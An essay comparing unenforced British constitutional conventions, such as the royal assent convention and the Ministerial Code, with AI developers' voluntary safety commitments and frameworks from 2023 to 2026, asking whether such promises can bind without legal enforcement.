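# Unenforced constitutional conventions and whether AI developers' voluntary safety commitments can hold in the same way

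## Conventions, royal assent and AI developers' promises

A constitutional convention is a rule of political conduct that those it governs regard as binding even though courts do not enforce it. Much of British government rests on such rules, and some have lasted for centuries. Since 2023, the companies building the most capable AI models have made public promises about how they will test those models, secure them and, if necessary, hold them back. These promises were also made without a court to enforce them. Whether they can last as conventions have depends on what sustains a convention without legal enforcement, and on exactly what the companies promised.

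### The power that monarchs do not use

The standard example of a convention concerns royal assent, the monarch's formal agreement, which turns a bill passed by Parliament into law. According to *1,000 words*, a short introduction from the British law blog Public Law for Everyone, a bill normally needs a majority in the House of Commons, a majority in the House of Lords (which the Commons can sometimes do without, under Acts of 1911 and 1949), and royal assent. The monarch has the legal power to withhold assent, but none has done so since 1708, when Queen Anne refused a bill about the Scottish militia, and nobody expects the present king to try.

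In law, a bill cannot become an Act without the King's approval, but in practice everyone involved treats his approval as certain. Public Law for Everyone says the convention covers what monarchs have done, what they ought to do and what they are likely to do. They have not refused assent for over three hundred years. They ought not to refuse it, because it would be undemocratic for a hereditary ruler to block a law that Parliament had passed. And they are very unlikely to refuse it, given the weight of the precedents and the sense of duty that goes with them.

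A sense of duty separates a convention from a habit. Nobody would complain if a king stopped walking his dogs after doing so every morning for forty years, but nearly everybody would accuse him of breaking a rule if he refused royal assent. The usual test for telling the two apart comes from the constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings and has three parts: the precedents, the actors' belief that a rule bound them, and the reason for the rule.

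Conventions differ from laws in what happens when someone breaks them. A judge can order a remedy for a breach of the law, while someone who breaks a convention faces criticism, loss of trust and perhaps retaliation from other politicians. Public Law for Everyone is slightly more cautious, saying only that nobody can enforce conventions "in any straightforward way" as they could a legal rule. That caution is fair, since courts have at times recognised conventions while declining to enforce them.

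The parties to a contract agree to it on a known date, each usually gets something in return, and either can sue if the other breaks it. The monarch's duty to approve bills comes with the crown, and each new monarch takes it on without negotiating. No monarch ever signed an undertaking to do so. AI developers' promises look more like contracts, since they have dates, named companies and in one case a page of signatures, but no one can sue to enforce them.

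If everyone agrees that the monarch must not refuse, Parliament could abolish the power and be done with it. Public Law for Everyone offers four reasons why such matters stay outside the law:

- No legislature can write a rule for every eventuality, so informal practice grows up around any constitution.
- Three centuries without a refusal leave little to repair.
- Keeping the power on paper lets monarchists and democrats each find something they like in the arrangement.
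- A convention is sometimes the most that anyone can get without disturbing a legal principle that others hold sacred.

The Sewel convention illustrates the last of these. Under it, the UK Parliament does not normally legislate on matters it has handed to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures unless they consent, but it remains legally free to do so without consent.

Conventions also settle whether ministers answer to Parliament and how a new government takes office after an election. The drawback is that these important matters depend on politicians' willingness to follow the conventions. Public Law for Everyone concludes that how relaxed anyone should be about this depends on how much trust politicians deserve.

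### Two words with other meanings

"Convention" has a second sense from game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The philosopher David Lewis used the word for a regularity that each party prefers to follow provided that the others follow it. Driving on the left in Britain is the usual example. British drivers keep left because other drivers do, and they switch sides in France without feeling guilty. "Coordination convention" is a convenient name for this kind of rule.

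People need no sense of duty to follow a coordination convention, because nobody gains by departing from it alone. A constitutional convention may require someone to give up an advantage he wants. One rule can be both, but the difference matters for AI. If a precaution delays a product by some months, a developer willing to accept the delay as long as rivals do too is in roughly the position of Lewis's driver, and mostly needs assurance about the others. Something else has to hold a developer to the promise if it would prefer to skip the precaution whatever its rivals do.

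The word "constitution" also causes confusion, because Anthropic gives that name to a document it uses in training, which describes how its Claude models should act and why. Constitutional conventions concern the conduct of people who hold power, so the matching question in AI is about the conduct of companies rather than models.

### What developers have promised

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable AI models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are the obvious cases. A voluntary commitment is a public promise by a developer that no law required it to make. There have been four main sets:

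- July 2023: seven companies promised the Biden White House to test models before release, guard them against theft and report on their limits.
- September 2023 onwards: developers one by one published safety frameworks, which are policies matching model capabilities to precautions, and addressed them to the public at large.
- May 2024: sixteen companies promised the British and South Korean governments, around a summit in Seoul, to set risk thresholds and publish frameworks.
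- September 2026: six companies signed an accord with President Trump on internal controls, outside audits and oversight by their boards.

None of the four came with a penalty of its own.

The seven companies that made commitments in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) lists eight commitments, which vary greatly in precision. An outsider could find out whether a company had let independent experts test a model before release, or had opened a channel for reporting security flaws. It is much harder to say what would count as failing to "prioritize" research on bias and privacy. The companies also undertook to build AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change, which they would presumably have tried to do anyway. The administration said it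 would keep reminding the companies of their responsibilities and would pursue legislation, but it named no consequence for a company that failed to meet its commitments.

Safety frameworks are more detailed. METR, a research organisation that studies dangerous capabilities in AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines these frameworks as protocols for keeping the risks of state-of-the-art models at an acceptable level. Anthropic's version, the Responsible Scaling Policy, dates from September 2023.

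Most frameworks center on a conditional promise. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington, gives an example. The developer first names a "tripwire" capability, such as the ability to coach a malicious novice well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. It then promises to release a model with this ability only if determined users reliably fail to get such coaching from the released version. It also promises to make theft of the model's weights very unlikely. The weights are the learned numbers needed to run the model, and anyone who has them can also strip out its safety training. A developer that cannot keep both promises should neither release the model nor even store it, which in practice probably means pausing development as its models approach the tripwire.

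The real policies of that period followed this pattern with varying strictness. OpenAI sorted risks into four levels and would release a model only if its risk, after precautions, was "medium" or lower. Anthropic borrowed the idea of graded safety levels from laboratories that handle dangerous organisms. Google DeepMind left itself more discretion. It had not yet decided which precautions each capability required, and if a model's capabilities outpaced its precautions, the company would halt work "or implement additional protocols".

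At Seoul, sixteen companies promised to do what only a few had done before. The signatories came from well beyond Silicon Valley, and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists Mistral AI, Cohere, Samsung, Naver, the Technology Innovation Institute and China's Zhipu among them. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). The original sixteen had planned to have frameworks ready for a summit in France in 2025. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found twelve frameworks to assess that December. METR's index, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, listed six signatories that had not published a framework by late 2025, including Mistral, Zhipu and Inflection. Inflection had also made the White House promises of 2023.

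The accord of September 2026 came from a different administration. Its signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, the chipmaker Nvidia, and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it has one page of text and one of signatures, and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, compared it to a constitution. "Morally binding" is the more accurate description, since constitutions usually contain law, and it is roughly how people describe a convention.

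### Promises without penalties

Breaking a promise may have consequences even when there is no set penalty. After Seoul, the non-profit Center for AI Safety came close to denying this in a newsletter issue, *Voluntary Commitments are Insufficient*. It called safety frameworks "voluntary and unenforceable", said companies could violate them without serious repercussions, and warned that the profit motive would weaken them. It wanted binding law instead.

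A reader with experience of voluntary commitments in other industries objected in a comment below the newsletter. The reader granted that such promises do not bind as contracts do, but argued that a company that abandons one looks untrustworthy to the public, to regulators and to its own staff. The company may be liable for deceptive advertising if it used the promise to advertise a product, and for misleading shareholders if its shares trade publicly. The reader added that large organisations build teams and procedures around a promise and then find them hard to dismantle, and that in many industries a voluntary scheme has been the first step towards a law.

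These pressures work in different ways. Courts enforce liability to customers or shareholders, so where it applies, the promise has an external enforcer, meaning a body outside the group that can impose a penalty, and no longer resembles a convention. Loss of reputation is much closer to what a monarch would face, and it depends on someone noticing the breach and being able to show others that it happened. Internal procedures can sustain a promise without any outsider watching, but only while the company's leaders don't interfere with them.

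### Which features of a convention do the promises have?

A convention has known parties, a line of precedents, and a public way to tell when someone has breached it. Royal assent is an unusually clear example of all three, so it sets a demanding standard. Developers' promises might fall some way short of that standard and still be worth having.

AI developers' promises most resemble a convention in having identifiable parties. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI made all four sets of promises, though membership otherwise varies. Amazon and Microsoft, for example, joined in 2023 and at Seoul but did not sign the accord. The recipients are less settled. The administration that received the 2023 promises has left office, and it is not obvious who now has the standing to complain if a company drops one of them. Royal assent does not have this difficulty, because there is one monarch at a time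 and Parliament is always there to object.

AI developers' promises have fewer precedents behind them than the royal assent convention does. The monarch has an occasion to keep the rule whenever a bill passes both Houses, which happens many times a year. A safety framework's central promise comes into play only when a model approaches a tripwire, so a developer can go a long time without having to give anything up to keep it. The framework's text may also change between occasions. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy from September 2023 to 2026. Revising a policy doesn't breach it, and developers have good reason to revise as they learn more about the risks. But a precedent supports a particular rule, and it carries less weight once that rule has changed. Defenders of the royal assent convention also argue that it has worked for three hundred years,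 an argument no one can yet make for leaving AI safety to voluntary promises.

Royal assent and developers' promises differ most in how easily a breach can be seen. Everyone can see when a bill reaches the monarch and whether assent follows, but even a developer may not be sure whether its model has reached a tripwire. As the Carnegie Endowment explains, the decisive experiment would give novices a model and some basic equipment and see whether they managed to make and release a weapon. Nobody can run that experiment, so developers use easier tests, such as questions about chemistry and biology. These can underestimate a model that would do better with different prompting or more tools, or overestimate one that has memorised similar questions. Under a voluntary framework, the person who judges whether the model has reached the tripwire usually works for the company.

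Newer frameworks have narrowed the gap but not closed it. In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* credited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI with fuller documents, but judged that frameworks still had "weak teeth". Some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or clarity about who makes the decision. The accord's signatories have since accepted a few duties with dates that outsiders can check. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work.

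## What makes a practice a binding convention

Lawyers have argued for well over a century about why politicians obey rules that no court will enforce. The argument starts with A. V. Dicey's *Introduction to the Study of the Law of the Constitution* (1885). Later writers have mostly rejected his answer.

### Dicey's answer: the law stands behind the convention

Dicey divided the rules of the British constitution into the "law of the constitution", which courts enforce, and conventions, or "constitutional morality", which they ignore. Besides royal assent, his examples of conventions include the rules that ministers resign when they lose the confidence of the House of Commons and that Parliament meets at least once a year. His claim that courts ignore conventions has dated. According to a post for the UK Constitutional Law Association, litigants increasingly ask courts to recognise a convention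 for a particular purpose.

Most of these rules concern powers that the law leaves to the Crown's discretion, such as dissolving Parliament or making treaties. The conventions govern how the monarch and ministers should use those powers. Dicey thought their ultimate aim was to make government follow the wishes of the electorate. That aim helps explain which breaches people forgive. In 1784 William Pitt the Younger remained prime minister although the Commons repeatedly voted against him, and he then won the general election. Dicey thought Pitt had overridden the customs of the constitution because he was keeping to its principles.

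Neither fear of impeachment nor public opinion, two explanations current in Dicey's time, fully explains why people obey conventions. In an impeachment, Parliament itself tries a minister, but it had impeached nobody for violating the constitution for more than a century and a half. A minister who feared impeachment would also have had a good reason not to summon Parliament at all. Dicey accepted that public opinion mattered but thought that citing it mostly restated the question. The public also condemns people who break contracts, yet many people break them even though courts can punish them.

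His own answer was that anyone who breaks a convention will sooner or later have to break the law. If ministers let two years go by without calling Parliament, that alone would break no law. But the Army (Annual) Act, which gave officers their legal power to discipline soldiers, lapsed unless Parliament renewed it each year. Once it lapsed, an officer who punished a disobedient soldier could be prosecuted. The government could no longer lawfully collect much of its revenue, or spend what did come in. Tax collectors would risk being sued, and the Governors of the Bank of England could lawfully refuse to hand over money. The ministers would therefore need hundreds of other people, many of them beyond their control, to break the law. The Commons could put a ministry that clung to office in the same position by refusing to pass the Army Act or the Act that authorised spending.

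Dicey's theory requires breaches of custom to end in breaches of law, and in 1914 he thought events had proved it right. For years the government had collected income tax at the start of each financial year under a Commons resolution, before any Act authorised it. Gibson Bowles sued the Bank of England for the tax it had deducted from his income, and won. His case showed that a custom cannot stand in for a law, which does not support Dicey's theory.

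Many conventions can be broken without anyone having to break the law. If a king refused assent to a bill, no official would have to do anything illegal. A prime minister who sat in the House of Lords could still lawfully collect taxes and pay the army. Even a government that failed to pass its budget might not have to act illegally, because, as Ivor Jennings pointed out, it still had standing powers to borrow.

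Dicey partly conceded the objection. In a footnote he allowed that a minister could break some conventions and suffer nothing worse than "blame or unpopularity", and elsewhere he said that the vaguer ones were obeyed to varying degrees. After these concessions, his theory covers only the few rules a government must keep to tax, spend and maintain an army lawfully, and the convention on royal assent is not one of them.

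### The Jennings test, applied to the prime minister's seat

Jennings looked instead at what politicians had done and what they thought they were doing. He asked whether there were precedents, whether the politicians believed a rule bound them, and whether there was a reason for the rule, but he did not require a yes to all three. "A single precedent with a good reason may be enough", he wrote, while a long string of precedents without a reason proves nothing unless it is certain that the people concerned regarded themselves as bound.

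The rule that the prime minister sits in the House of Commons, which Gardner (2014) lists among the standard British conventions, is a useful test case. It has strong precedents. Lord Salisbury, who left office in 1902, was the last prime minister to govern from the Lords. When the Earl of Home became prime minister in 1963, he gave up his peerage and won a seat in the Commons within weeks. The rule also has a strong reason behind it, because votes in the Commons decide whether a government survives, and its head should answer to the MPs who cast them.

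The evidence about belief is less clear. Home almost certainly felt bound in 1963, since few people give up an earldom unless they feel they have to. George V chose Stanley Baldwin over Lord Curzon in 1923, but how far Curzon's peerage was the reason is open to dispute. Lord Halifax was a serious candidate to succeed Neville Chamberlain in 1940, and Roy Jenkins, a biographer of Churchill, saw little doubt that Halifax could have had the post if he had wanted it. If Jenkins was right, either there was no firm rule in 1923 or politicians were ready to set it aside in wartime. The test confirms that the convention exists today but doesn't show when it began.

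### What the test leaves open

The legal scholars Perry and Tucker, in *Top-Down Constitutional Conventions*, find a logical flaw in the question about belief. If a convention comes into being because people believe it binds them, then the first people to believe this were wrong, because no convention existed yet. Every convention would therefore begin as a mistake about the constitution, which may be true of a few but would be odd if true of all.

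Their repair comes from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a social rule rests on "acceptance" rather than belief. To accept a rule is to proceed as though it holds. People who accept one praise those who keep it, criticise those who don't, regard similar criticism from others as fair, and use words such as "ought" and "wrong". They can choose to do this, and can do it for practical reasons. A politician who argued in 1923 that peers should no longer lead governments need not have misread any history. He could have been adopting a standard and holding his colleagues to it. Perry and Tucker therefore restate the test in two parts. There is a convention that people in a certain role ought to act in a certain way if, and only if:

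- they act that way often enough; and
- enough constitutional actors accept that they ought to.

On this version, a convention can survive a mistake about its history. Politicians who keep a rule because they wrongly think their grandparents kept it are still keeping it and criticising those who don't. The convention is at risk if someone exposes the error and they stop. Acceptance can also lapse without anyone deciding to abandon the rule. *Forget Me Not* (2026), a post on the Canadian constitutional law blog Double Aspect, describes the risk that people may simply forget conventions, so that the constitution changes "in a fit of general absent-mindedness".

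Perry and Tucker don't specify how often is "often enough", but they read Jennings as saying that a good reason lowers the number of precedents needed. A change Dicey witnessed shows why even one precedent might be enough, and why nobody can be sure at the time that it is. In the 1830s Robert Peel lost a general election and stayed in office until the new House of Commons defeated him. In 1868 Benjamin Disraeli lost one and resigned without waiting for Parliament to meet. William Gladstone did the same in 1874, Disraeli in 1880 and Gladstone again in 1886. By 1914 Dicey was calling this a new convention that "all but compels" a defeated government to resign.

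Disraeli had a good reason to resign in 1868, since voters had in effect chosen the other side. But his resignation became a precedent because later politicians followed it. Had Gladstone stayed on in 1874, historians would probably remember Disraeli's resignation as a personal decision.

Nobody can give an authoritative ruling when people disagree about a convention, either. In 1992 the Labour leader, Neil Kinnock, claimed that it was his party's turn to supply the Speaker, who chairs the House of Commons. The two main parties had taken turns since the 1960s. The Conservatives answered that no such convention existed and that the majority party had supplied the Speaker since the Second World War. Both sides had precedents. The House elected a Labour MP, Betty Boothroyd, which fitted Kinnock's theory, but in 2000 it broke the alternation by replacing her with another Labour MP.

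When nobody has the authority to rule on whether a convention is binding, people tend to judge by what happens when it is broken. Dicey noticed that when a politician broke a supposed convention and got away with it, others would conclude that it had never been part of the constitution. This reasoning makes conventions look more reliable than they are, because any convention that is broken without consequence no longer counts as one.

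### Who owes the duty, and to whom

Geoffrey Marshall and Graeme Moodie, whom Gardner quotes, define conventions as rules "considered to be binding by and upon those who operate the constitution". Under this definition, the people bound by a convention are also the people whose opinion makes it binding. Voters and newspapers may complain about a breach, but their opinion alone doesn't create a convention.

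In *The nature of constitutional convention* (1999), Jaconelli argues that the term "constitutional convention" properly applies only to social rules governing relations between political parties or between institutions of government, though writers use it for any regular habit of government. On this view, a party's rules for managing its own members are not conventions, however faithfully the members follow them.

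Reciprocity is one explanation of why conventions between rivals bind. A new British government does not read most of the ministerial papers of a predecessor from another party. Ministers could often gain from reading them, but they will one day leave behind papers of their own. Similarly, the party that last held a parliamentary seat decides when to hold the by-election to fill it, a courtesy that each side needs sooner or later.

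So far this gives a party a motive to follow a convention, but not a duty. The duty comes from fairness, because a party that was protected by a rule in opposition ought to accept its limits in office. English property law has a comparable principle. In *Halsall v Brizell* (1956), a judge held that householders who wanted to use an estate's private roads and drains had to pay their share of the upkeep. This kind of argument doesn't require an original promise, so it suits conventions, which often began without one.

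Reciprocity depends on the parties changing places, so a party that expects to stay in power for a generation has less to fear from setting a bad example. It also explains little about the monarch, who never changes places with Parliament. In *The Normativity of Constitutional Conventions*, a thesis on Britain, the United States and Greece, Doudonis (2020) argues instead that conventions bind because they coordinate political actors towards a shared goal of greater democratic accountability. This account fits the monarch better, since royal restraint leaves elected politicians to answer for the laws they pass, though it fits the rule about a predecessor's papers less naturally.

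In *The Pirate's Code*, the American scholar Tushnet describes a convention as a regular practice that people feel obliged to follow because they think it serves the public good and helps institutions work. Jennings tied duty to purpose less closely, allowing that a rule might survive without a reason if everyone felt bound by it. If Tushnet is right, that sense of duty should fade once people no longer see the point of the rule.

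### How conventions come to resemble laws

Dicey's two groups leave no room for anything in between. Nick Barber, in *Laws and Constitutional Conventions* (2009), treats laws and conventions as two kinds of social rule that differ in how formal they are. As Perry and Tucker explain his view, a typical convention is informal because it lacks three things that a legal system supplies: an official mark by which to recognise the rule, a procedure for making or changing it, and an institution to rule on breaches.

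Politicians can give a convention the features of law one at a time. They may write it down, then agree on who can amend the text, then appoint someone to investigate complaints. The convention looks more like law at each stage, although Parliament has passed no statute and no court has issued an order. Ahmed, Albert and Perry likewise challenge the sharp line between convention and law in their work on how courts treat conventions.

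A convention can have formal rules and procedures without binding enforcement. The Ministerial Code, which sets out how British ministers should behave, has a published text and an adviser who investigates possible breaches, which is more than most conventions have. When Baroness Warsi reported that arrangements for a visit to Pakistan might have created an apparent conflict of interest, the prime minister referred the matter to the adviser, who cleared her of any serious breach. Unlike a court's ruling, his findings were not binding.

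### Conventions made by declaration

The Code also raises the question of whether people can create a convention on purpose. A declared convention is said to begin with a statement by those it binds rather than with long practice. Perry and Tucker's broader term, "top-down conventions", also covers rules that one person lays down for others. They describe traditional conventions as bottom-up.

Some rules arise only after a habit spreads, while others take effect as soon as someone makes them. Suppose some rich people announce that they will leave most of their money to charity, and urge others to do the same. If the habit spreads, a social rule may follow, but only because the announcement influenced what others did. The parties to a contract, by contrast, have an obligation once they sign, without any habit developing first. Rules can also be made this way outside the law. The chair of a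 conference panel can announce that speakers will take questions in threes, and that is then the rule, because people at conferences already accept that chairs decide such things.

The same argument applies to the Ministerial Code. In 1945, Clement Attlee's government compiled the instructions that later became the Code, and for decades ministers regarded them as guidelines. After the government published the document in 1992, politicians and journalists began to treat it as a set of binding rules. When critics accused the minister David Mellor of improperly accepting gifts that year, an opponent cited the exact paragraph, and even Mellor's defenders based their arguments on the text. He eventually resigned. Ministers now consistently follow the Code and accept that they ought to, which is enough to establish an ordinary bottom-up convention that ministers must do as the Code says.

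But the prime minister alone decides what the Code says. The convention therefore gives the prime minister a power to make rules, and a new rule binds ministers as soon as it is added. A 1995 amendment required them not to "knowingly mislead Parliament". Another, in 2007, required them to seek advice before taking certain jobs after leaving office, which had been optional. On Perry and Tucker's account, neither rule needed precedents to become binding, though only rules of constitutional importance count as conventions, and one about ministers' social media accounts does not. Prime ministers can also dismiss ministers, so it is hard to tell from outside how much ministers obey because they accept the rules and how much because they want to keep their jobs.

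Many scholars deny that anyone can create a convention by declaring it. Aileen McHarg argues that politicians and institutions cannot create binding constitutional rules by themselves, and Jaconelli holds that a convention consists of matching actions and expectations, which take time to form. In 2013 the McKay Commission, which wanted a convention that laws for England should have the consent of English MPs, likewise warned that this "has to emerge from practice". On this view, a declaration without practice is only a policy, a statement of what the speaker intends to do, which the speaker can change.

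Perry and Tucker agree with the sceptics that an officeholder who makes a promise binds only herself, whereas a convention also binds her successors. They also agree that some famous declarations worked only through influence. In the 1940s Lord Salisbury and Lord Addison reached an understanding that the House of Lords would not block a bill at an early stage if the government had promised it in its election manifesto. The two lords kept to it and encouraged others to do so, and the convention grew from what the peers then did.

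An institution outlasts the people in it, though, so perhaps its promises can too. In 2013 the Supreme Court and the Ministry of Justice signed an agreement dividing responsibilities between them. The Court was only four years old, so it had hardly any record of keeping agreements. Perry and Tucker reply that it was joining an older practice, because British governmental bodies in general have made and mostly kept such agreements since the colonial conferences that began in 1887.

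Both camps therefore agree that a declaration alone binds no one. The sceptics require that people follow the declared rule itself, while Perry and Tucker require only an established practice of following declarations of that kind. Where neither exists, both camps would have to call the declaration a policy.

Perry and Tucker conclude, more surprisingly, that the Sewel convention on seeking the devolved legislatures' consent would still bind even if Parliament generally broke it, provided that government bodies kept most of their other agreements. That follows from their theory, but it is hard to see how such a convention would help the Scottish Parliament. They also point out that a prime minister could strengthen the habit of obeying the Code by adding rules that ministers would have followed anyway. A high rate of compliance may therefore show only that the rules require very little.

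Declared conventions have the advantage of a written text. Lord Sewel's original statement in 1998 left it unclear whether the rule covered laws that changed the devolved institutions' own powers. A later government guidance note said that it did, and anyone arguing otherwise has since had to address the note. But whoever drafts the text can write it to suit themselves. Many monarchs with different interests shaped the convention on royal assent without meaning to make a rule. A declared convention usually comes from a few people acting together, and Perry and Tucker think it deserves more suspicion for that reason.

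### A checklist

These authors disagree about a good deal, but their work yields five questions to ask about a practice that people already follow:

- Are there identifiable parties? It should be possible to say whom the rule binds, and whether it binds their successors too.
- Is the rule clear enough to break? Blurred edges are normal, and Dicey could not say exactly when the Lords must yield to the Commons. But some conduct has to count as a plain breach.
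- Do the parties accept it as an obligation, or do they follow it only while it suits them?
- Is there a reason for it? With a good one, a few precedents may be enough. Without one, Jennings wanted to be certain that people felt bound.
- Do others criticise breaches? It is a good sign if the accused argue that they kept the rule, as Mellor's defenders did, and a bad one if they reply that there is no rule to keep.

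## Why royal assent has not been refused since 1708

No monarch ever announced an end to the royal veto. William III, who reigned from 1689 to 1702, refused assent to six bills, according to MDWiki's *Scottish Militia Bill*. The constitutional lawyer William Anson thought these refusals were probably connected to the Bill of Rights of 1689, according to a 1913 article in Papers Past, New Zealand's newspaper archive. The Bill of Rights had curbed the Crown's claimed powers to suspend laws and to excuse people from obeying them. Since the king could no longer set an Act aside, he had more reason to refuse assent to a bill he opposed.

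Refusing a bill already had political consequences. In 1694 William turned down a bill to keep holders of Crown offices out of the Commons, and MPs resolved that whoever had advised him was an enemy of the country. In 1693 he had also refused a bill for regular elections, but he accepted a similar one at the end of 1694.

### The Scottish Militia Bill

British History Online's *House of Lords Journal Volume 18* shows that on 11 March 1708 Queen Anne approved eleven of the twelve bills put to her in the House of Lords and refused the one for "settling the Militia" of Scotland. A clerk announced the refusal with the formula "La Raine se avisera", meaning that the Queen would think about it. PSA Parliaments' *Braking the law* (2020) explains that some writers give the year as 1707 because the English new year then began on 25 March.

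At the same sitting, the Queen told both Houses of news she had received that morning: a French fleet had left Dunkirk, heading north, with "the Pretender" on board. This was James Stuart, the Catholic claimant to her throne. The bill would have organised an armed force in Scotland just as he was on his way there, and some people suspected the Scots might be disloyal.

The Journal records the refusal without naming anyone who advised it. But Craig (2019), in *Could the Government Advise the Queen to Refuse Royal Assent*, follows the legal scholar Colin Munro in saying that the Queen acted on her ministers' advice. The Lords' reaction fits that account, since they showed no sign of feeling overruled and, before adjourning, appointed a committee to draft an address thanking her for the news about the invasion. In the last refusal, therefore, the Queen was carrying out her government's change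 of mind in an emergency rather than defying elected politicians. In 2019 this became an awkward precedent for lawyers who thought that ministers had no say in royal assent.

### How the veto fell out of use

Parliamentum's *No Discretion*, a post on a Canadian constitutional blog, links the veto to a time when ministers kept their jobs by pleasing the monarch. As ministers came to depend on the Commons instead, they also gained control over which bills passed it. In a 1912 debate recorded in UK Parliament's *Clause 7*, an MP said of a proposed Irish government that its ministers were unlikely to carry a bill one day and ask for its refusal the next. The same was true at Westminster, where bills that ministers disliked seldom reached the monarch.

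Monarchs could also stop a measure before it reached them for assent. In 1783 George III let it be known that he would regard any peer who voted for a bill reorganising the East India Company as his enemy. The Lords rejected the bill, and he replaced the government with one led by William Pitt. In 1801 Pitt wanted to let Catholics sit in Parliament. The King believed that agreeing would break his coronation oath, and Pitt resigned without getting a bill through. In 1807 another ministry tried to open senior army posts to Catholics. George III demanded that its members promise never to raise the subject again, and when they refused, he replaced them. He never refused assent to a bill, but he blocked Catholic emancipation for as long as he was able to rule.

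George IV hated Catholic relief at least as much as his father had, but he had fewer options. In March 1829 he parted with the Duke of Wellington's cabinet over the relief bill, then took the ministers back within hours because nobody else could form a government. The bill passed, and he assented to it. This is one of the few times a monarch clearly wanted to refuse assent, and it is hard to tell whether he gave it out of duty or because he had no alternative ministers.

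Some bills can be stopped before they reach royal assent. Parliament needs the monarch's consent before it can pass a bill that affects the Crown's powers or private interests. Royal Central, a news site about the monarchy, says the monarch refuses this consent only on ministers' advice. In 1999 ministers used it to stop a backbencher's bill that would have required a vote in Parliament before military action against Iraq. Few people noticed, and because the bill never passed, there was no need to refuse it royal assent.

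By the middle of the nineteenth century, observers were calling the veto extinct. Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 that the Queen would have to sign her own death warrant if both Houses sent it to her. An official Canadian order of 1882, quoted in Parliamentum, called the power "obsolete and practically non-existent" and added that ministers who could not accept a bill should resign. Parliamentum places the change somewhere in the eighteenth century but says nobody can date it exactly. Evidence about belief, which the Jennings test requires, is thin throughout this period. The Canadian scholar Peter Hogg knew of no monarch or governor who had ever explicitly acknowledged a duty to assent, although Parliamentum says the monarchy's website has since done so.

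### George V and Irish Home Rule

The power to refuse assent, supposedly extinct, was being discussed again within fifty years. In 1912 H. H. Asquith's Liberal government introduced a bill to give Ireland its own parliament. Protestants in Ulster, who would have been a minority under that parliament, began to arm. The House of Lords would normally have rejected the bill, but since the Parliament Act 1911 it could only delay legislation of this kind. The King was therefore the only person left with the legal power to block the bill.

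Many people told the King to use his veto. Andrew Bonar Law, the leader of the Conservative opposition, warned him in 1912 that he might have to choose between accepting the bill and finding ministers who would support a veto, and that half his subjects would blame him either way. The Henson Journals describe an audience at which the clergyman Hensley Henson told the King that the power of delay the Lords had lost now belonged to the Crown. If the King refused the bill and the voters then endorsed it, Henson argued, he could sign it without losing credit. Henson came away thinking that the King was swayed by whoever had spoken to him last. The King remarked that the sovereign ought always to be a woman, because nobody would put such pressure on a woman.

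A correspondent in The Spectator's *The King and the Constitution* (1913) observed that many people still thought the veto was real, at least as a means of delay. *The King and Politics* (1914), in New Zealand's Daily News, reported that by January 1914 ordinary people were also appealing personally to the King to withhold assent, and attributed the campaign to "irrational excitement". According to Century Ireland's *Asquith visits Buckingham Palace as Home Rule crisis deepens* (1914), the rumour at the London Stock Exchange in March was that the King had already told Asquith he would not sign.

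Asquith replied that the veto had been dead since Queen Anne's reign. In a 1913 memorandum, he told the King that two centuries of tradition required a monarch to accept ministers' advice in the end, and that one who did not would become the plaything of the parties. The King had reason to take such warnings seriously, because a revolution had driven out the king of Portugal in 1910.

George V did not simply accept that the power to refuse assent was dead. Historians have reconstructed from his papers that he thought he should not refuse without convincing evidence that doing so would avert a national disaster or at least calm the country, and he saw no such evidence. Craig says the King "very nearly" withheld assent, which may be too strong, but he did weigh the likely results. He assented on 18 September 1914, six weeks into the First World War. Signing was easier for him because Parliament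 suspended the Act until the war was over and the government promised a further bill to accommodate Ulster, both of which are noted in Century Ireland's *Home Rule for Ireland receives Royal Assent* (1914).

So the 1914 precedent supports the rule, but the King who set it seems to have thought refusing assent was unwise more than forbidden. In Hart's sense, Asquith accepted the rule more clearly than the King did.

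### The argument of 2019

In 2019 ministers lost control over which bills passed. In January MPs rejected Theresa May's agreement for leaving the European Union by 230 votes, and then kept her government in office by 325 votes to 306. A cross-party group wanted a law forcing her to ask the EU for more time. The Commons' rules gave government business priority, which would ordinarily have blocked such a bill, but a majority of MPs voted to set those rules aside. A bill might now reach the Queen against the government's wishes, and lawyers began to argue about whether ministers could advise her to refuse it.

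Craig thought that ministers could advise the Queen to refuse assent and that she should probably follow their advice. The monarch uses nearly all her legal powers on ministers' advice, and several standard textbooks applied the same rule to assent. His best argument was that MPs could throw out ministers who gave outrageous advice, but would have no one to hold to account if the Queen overruled her ministers. He also had a fairly recent example from overseas. In 1980 the British government prepared to advise refusal of a bill from New South Wales, and the state let the bill lapse. In a later post, *Executive Versus Legislature in the UK*, Craig (2019) added that voters choose a government and its manifesto as well as a local MP, so ministers have a democratic claim of their own. He conceded that neither side had a monopoly on democracy.

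In *Endangering Constitutional Government* (2019), Stephen Laws, formerly the government's chief drafter of legislation, and the Oxford lawyer Richard Ekins were more guarded. They wrote that ministers "might plausibly" advise the Queen to refuse assent if MPs got a bill through by abusing procedure with the Speaker's help. They would not say what she should do if given that advice.

The legal philosopher John Finnis preferred delaying a bill to refusing it assent. In *Royal Assent* (2019), he argued that bills reach the monarch through the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, and that no rule sets a deadline for passing them on. The minister could hold a bill back, perhaps until the session ended and the bill died, so the Queen would never receive conflicting advice from Parliament and her ministers.

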